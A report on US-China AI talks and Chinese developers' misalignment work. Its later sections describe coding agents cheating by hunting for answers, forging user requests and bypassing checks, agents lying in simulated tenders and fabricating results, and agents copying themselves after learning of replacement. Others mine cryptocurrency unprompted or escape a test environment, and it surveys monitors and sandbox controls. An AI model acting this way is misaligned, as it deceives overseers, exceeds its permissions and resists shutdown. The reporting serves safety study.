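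A crisis channel would work only if the government knew what had happened, which would require somebody in the company to notice first. OpenAI's agents alerted no one. In China, a developer following TC260's emergency guide would find no category for such an event. Officials on the other side would also have to answer the call. The Korea Times recalls that during the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and they declined to talk. Even a working channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the newspaper's columnist also wants companies and researchers to exchange information directly.

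Bureaucracy could be as much of an obstacle as mistrust. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries divide responsibility for AI among many offices. It warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, agree on thresholds and follow up.

### November and December

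Bessent gave the most detailed American account of the dialogue in a speech that Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also said they were establishing the direct channel for warnings, so it was apparently unfinished. Five days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

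Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times had expected this meeting to count as the next exchange in the dialogue. If it did, the two sides had little time to compare safety tests, because they also had to cover trade, Taiwan, Iran and farm exports in about an hour. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

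The next day, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and also cites Xinhua's more general report of Xi's words. The two accounts are compatible, since a machine that fires without permission is not under human control. But Xi's phrase could cover any AI system, from a missile to a chatbot, and Bessent's does not specify which military actions count as major.

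American officials have named several practical uses for the talks, including keeping models away from terrorists, comparing tests and preventing an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Xi has described their purpose more broadly, as managing AI for good and keeping it under human control, and Chinese accounts still call the technology AI. The broader language may help China avoid promising anything before it knows what the United States will do about chips. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that Washington would continue to restrict sales of the most advanced chips.

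Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that both sides may prefer to start with a relatively easy subject, such as agriculture, and counted AI among the harder ones (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

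## 2024–2026: what Chinese developers do about misalignment

DeepSeek and Xiaomi have described how their AI agents cheated by searching for the answers to training exercises, and how engineers tried to stop them. Chinese companies have more pledges than results to show on other kinds of misalignment, and many still publish little about whether their models could deceive people or get out of control.

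### Two pledges

Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, made the more demanding promise in May 2024, when it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each signatory promised to publish a framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep those risks below its limits.

Companies everywhere have found this hard to put into practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve developers' frameworks and finds many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that copied every good practice its peers had adopted would score 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risks. That helps outsiders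 see what Z.ai looks for, but the Seoul promise was mainly about what a company would do after a bad result.

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the domestic pledge under a state-backed industry alliance. Zhang and colleagues quote their promise to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, using "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and "alignment checks". The companies set no thresholds, so a signatory could find in an alignment check that its model lies to users and still release it without breaking this part of the pledge.

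### Yellow and red lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to supply the missing thresholds in a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published with Concordia AI. The framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. If the model crosses the yellow line, the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

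One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". If a model started to match specialists on written questions about laboratory work, that would be a reason to treat it as having crossed a yellow line. Such a model might help a beginner, although answering questions is much easier than guiding somebody through an experiment. The developer would then strengthen its safeguards and run harder tests. If the tests showed that the model enabled beginners to do dangerous work they previously could not do, it would have crossed the red line.

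Self-replication could work in a similar way. If a model copies itself to another computer when testers give it the tools and tell it to, it has shown a worrying skill. It would be far more dangerous if it did this unprompted, on a network with real defences, and kept the copy running after people tried to remove it.

In 2025 the laboratory tested recent frontier models in seven areas, including hacking, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems, and placed all of them in the green or yellow zones. In a later round, researchers found that contaminating 1–5% of a model's data could make it dishonest about unrelated subjects. They also studied agents that add to their own memory and tools as they work. Such an agent could be in the green zone at release and leave it later, so one assessment before release is not enough.

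The framework is only a template for companies to adopt, and the laboratory has no power to stop a release. It also works best for a developer that keeps its weights private, since nobody can suspend a model once its weights are published.

### Who publishes test results

Chow reports in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without disclosing it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tests covered self-replication and hacking. Chow adds that, unlike American companies, Chinese companies do not announce such findings.

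An earlier count found that three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluations. A later one, covering June 2025 to May 2026, found that five of ten had. The share appears to have doubled, from 23% to 50%, but the two counts are not directly comparable because they cover different numbers of companies. If the later count left out three companies that published nothing, the like-for-like share would be five of 13, an increase from 23% to 38%. The counts also don't measure the quality of the evaluations, since a company could qualify with either a single hacking test or a long report on deception.

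The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek a failing grade, but also failed the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, which came last. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, relying mostly on what each had made public and on a survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the survey. A company that tests carefully but publishes little would get a bad grade from this method, so DeepSeek's failure is better evidence of secrecy than of neglect. Secrecy is still a problem, because outsiders cannot check a company's tests.

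State-backed testers have begun to look at some of the same dangers. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026. The benchmark had previously focused on content, attacks and applications.

In an earlier test, CAICT and Ant Group examined the steps that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before answering and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the testers called this a new type of content risk. An alignment researcher would read the same steps for signs that the model was planning to mislead someone. If a company trained R1 to keep politically sensitive content out of its reasoning, those signs might be harder to find.

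### The Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Concordia AI has been running its own tests since 2025, so its results do not depend on what companies choose to disclose. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitor covers models from 15 developers in China and abroad and four risks: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Its risk indices combine measures of what a model can do and how safely it behaves, so a model's index rises if it gets better at hacking and its safeguards stay the same. A highly capable model with strong safeguards may score no worse than a weak model that has few safeguards.

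Two of the tests show what "safely" means here. StrongReject uses 31 methods to get around a model's refusals. MASK tests honesty by checking whether a model will contradict what it appears to believe when it has a reason to. A model can score well on MASK despite factual errors, because the test compares its answers with its apparent beliefs, not with the facts. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions to the people supervising it.

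The early results were poor. In Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only 40% of models scored above 80 on StrongReject, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. Just four models scored above 80 for honesty, and 30% scored below 50. Refusal rates had barely improved in a year.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in the first quarter of the year while safety against loss of control stagnated. This is expected, given how companies train models. Engineers can collect thousands of harmful requests, teach a model to refuse them and measure the result the same day. Listing every situation in which a model might deceive someone is much harder, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

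In August, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, so changes in method may explain part of the increase. An index that includes a threshold can also jump after a modest improvement in a model's skills, so the increase does not mean that a catastrophe had become several times more likely. But the rise is consistent with the May report, since models were becoming more capable while an important part of their safety was not improving.

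### How DeepSeek's agents cheated

The most revealing Chinese work on misalignment is in engineering papers mainly about other subjects. To train a coding agent, a company gives it exercises such as repairing a faulty program, each in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment). Software scores each attempt, usually by running tests, and the company adjusts the model so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely.

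If the agent copies an existing correct repair, it gets the same high score as if it had written the repair itself. Training then makes it more likely to look for existing answers next time. This is the reward hacking that the Peking University survey described in 2023.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system DeepSeek uses to run these exercises. One unit handles about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, far too many for people to watch. Most of the paper is about making the system fast and cheap, but it lists "Agent execution is untrustworthy" among the facts its designers had to plan around.

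DeepSeek's agents searched logs and internal communication channels for leftover answers. They tried to forge requests that seemed to come from the user, and to replace a basic program to get around checks. After the engineers restricted access to files, one agent tried to read the protected files indirectly and damaged the file system, which had to shut down. Other agents looked outside the sandbox, for instance by installing a newer release of software that might already contain the feature they were supposed to write.

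Some of the damage was accidental. One agent searched every file on its computer for a piece of text and read one that crashed the whole system. Another ran a command that prints the same output forever, and filled tens of gigabytes of storage. Huang and colleagues keep these cases separate from the search for answers. The distinction is useful because an agent that crashes a computer by mistake needs better engineering around it, whereas one that forges a request is pursuing the wrong goal.

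DeepSeek responded by limiting what agents can reach. Its rules protect logs and internal channels even from an agent with full administrator rights inside its sandbox. Each task has its own list of permitted network connections. Other agents build the exercises, so DeepSeek gives them separate accounts and deletes their leftover files before anyone else uses the sandbox.

These measures treat the agent as a possible intruder and do not try to change its goals. That is sensible when nobody knows how to change them reliably, but it means engineers must find each gap before an agent does. Huang and colleagues say their access controls solve only part of the problem. Their experiments measured speed and memory use, not how much the controls reduced cheating. DeepSeek was slightly more confident in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a model trained with the system, writing that it uses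 the controls to "prevent such attempts". It also reported that some agents had exploited recently disclosed security flaws, and it listed containing misbehaviour among the main obstacles to training at this scale.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for a similar reason, to do well on a test. In the cases DeepSeek has described, its agents stayed within much narrower limits. But an agent that learns to look for answers wherever it can gain access will become more dangerous as it gets better at gaining access.

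### Training against cheating

Xiaomi tried to change the model as well as its surroundings. Early in the development of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its engineers noticed that the model tended to cheat when repairing programs. They wrote training examples from these cases and added them at an intermediate stage of training, before the main practice on exercises.

They also built a "hack agent" to attack the exercises before any model trained on them. To check that an exercise works, engineers install the correct repair and then remove it, but traces can remain, which is a common leak. The hack agent checks for known leaks of this kind and looks for new ones. The engineers then close them and run the agent again. It found many ways to cheat that they had never seen a model use and that their usual cleaning did not cover. This suggests that the method is useful, but also that exercises nobody has searched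 so carefully may have similar flaws. The result also depends on the hack agent being at least as good at finding them as the model in training.

Cleaning cannot remove every opportunity to cheat, because an agent may need internet access or the project's own files to complete the task legitimately. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that researchers used to address this problem while training Qwen-Turbo, an Alibaba model. The monitor checks what an agent does during an exercise as well as the final result. If the agent looks up the original repair or alters the tests, the monitor lowers the reward for that behaviour, even though the program now works.

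This addresses the cause more directly because it removes the reward for cheating. But a model that is penalised whenever the monitor catches it might learn to do the work honestly, or it might learn to cheat in ways the monitor does not recognise. In both cases the monitor would detect less cheating. Xiaomi's approach of using an adversary to look for new tricks would help distinguish the two.

Academic work has covered other kinds of misalignment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted papers in mid-2025 on deception and on "unlearning", which means removing knowledge from a trained model. The companies' published work on cheating is more detailed, probably because cheating wastes their money, while convincing deception may cost them nothing until somebody notices it. A model that copies answers in training will be worse at writing programs for paying customers.

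### What outsiders have observed

In September 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. Most were experiments, many of them designed to provoke failure. The Straits Times published the findings in *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*.

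In a March experiment, agents competed for a customer's contract in a simulated tender. Researchers told each agent what its product could do and what the customer wanted. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview or Moonshot's Kimi-K2 made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and those running on DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models behaved similarly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that Chinese training is to blame. The results are still relevant to China because the ministries' guidelines in May listed bidding as a job for agents.

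Another team, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gave 11 agents tasks with missing files or broken tools. Agents built on both Chinese and American models guessed, simulated results or fabricated files instead of admitting failure. The researchers distinguish this from chatbots inventing facts, because these agents had information showing that the task had failed.

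Other cases were closer to loss of control. Researchers at Fudan University reported in March 2025 that an agent running on an Alibaba model copied itself to another environment, without being told to, after reading that it was about to be replaced. An agent called ROME, built by an Alibaba-linked team, connected from Alibaba's cloud to an outside machine and used the company's computing power to mine cryptocurrency, also without instructions. Security systems detected and stopped this, and there was no sign that the agent had established itself elsewhere. The ROME case is more telling than the Fudan case because no experimenter had set up a threat for the agent to respond to.

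GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks, has had the closest outside examination. The security company Irregular told the model not to reproduce computer code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers by breaking the rule, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A test that checked only the answers would have missed this. GLM-5.3 also refused none of Irregular's hacking tasks, which makes it easier to misuse but does not show that it has goals of its own.

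The two reports of Kimi K3 escaping from a test in August describe the same episode. Frontier Security was testing the model in an environment that belonged to the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Moon (2026) writes in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* that the model found loopholes in the environment, while Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, stressed that the model lacked guardrails of its own. Both the loopholes and the lack of guardrails were at fault, but the lack of guardrails matters more for an open model, because Moonshot doesn't control how carefully other people build the environments where Kimi K3 runs.

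Reuters concluded that no Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet. Kimi K3 did get online, so this conclusion depends on a fairly strict definition of escape, perhaps one that requires an agent to leave its operators' control and stay out of it. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that outsiders don't know whether China has had an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because companies might not report it.

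### Why developers do not do more

The large developers rarely explain themselves. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said that they test their systems regularly, but neither they nor Z.ai answered Reuters' questions. People who deal with the developers give most of the explanations, which concern compliance, computing power and competition.

The developers whom Alvin Wang Graylin met in Shanghai mostly thought of safety as following the rules, which takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues count 31 categories of risk in the 2025 national standard for generative AI, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A safety team could spend all its time documenting these and never test whether a model hides its abilities. But companies used to compulsory tests would probably run a test for deception if the regulator added one.

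Alex Colville partly blames the safety problems of some Chinese models on a shortage of computing power. This is a more sympathetic excuse, because chips running safety tests can't be used for training. But it doesn't explain why DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and hacking and then withheld the results, since publishing them would have required no chips.

Competition probably explains that silence better. A company that admits its model can copy itself may alarm customers and regulators and look less safe than a rival that says nothing. Developers also compete on benchmark scores, and a model that obeys an instruction not to recall memorised code may score lower than one that ignores it. Moonshot did accept a lower hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so developers do not always give in to commercial pressure. American companies face the same pressures, but Reuters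 notes that Chinese companies have had less public scrutiny and that their employees and executives have made no comparable calls for a slowdown.

Some Chinese developers are now hiring for safety work. Two people familiar with Chinese laboratories told Reuters that companies including Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi were setting up teams to assess catastrophic risks. Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department.
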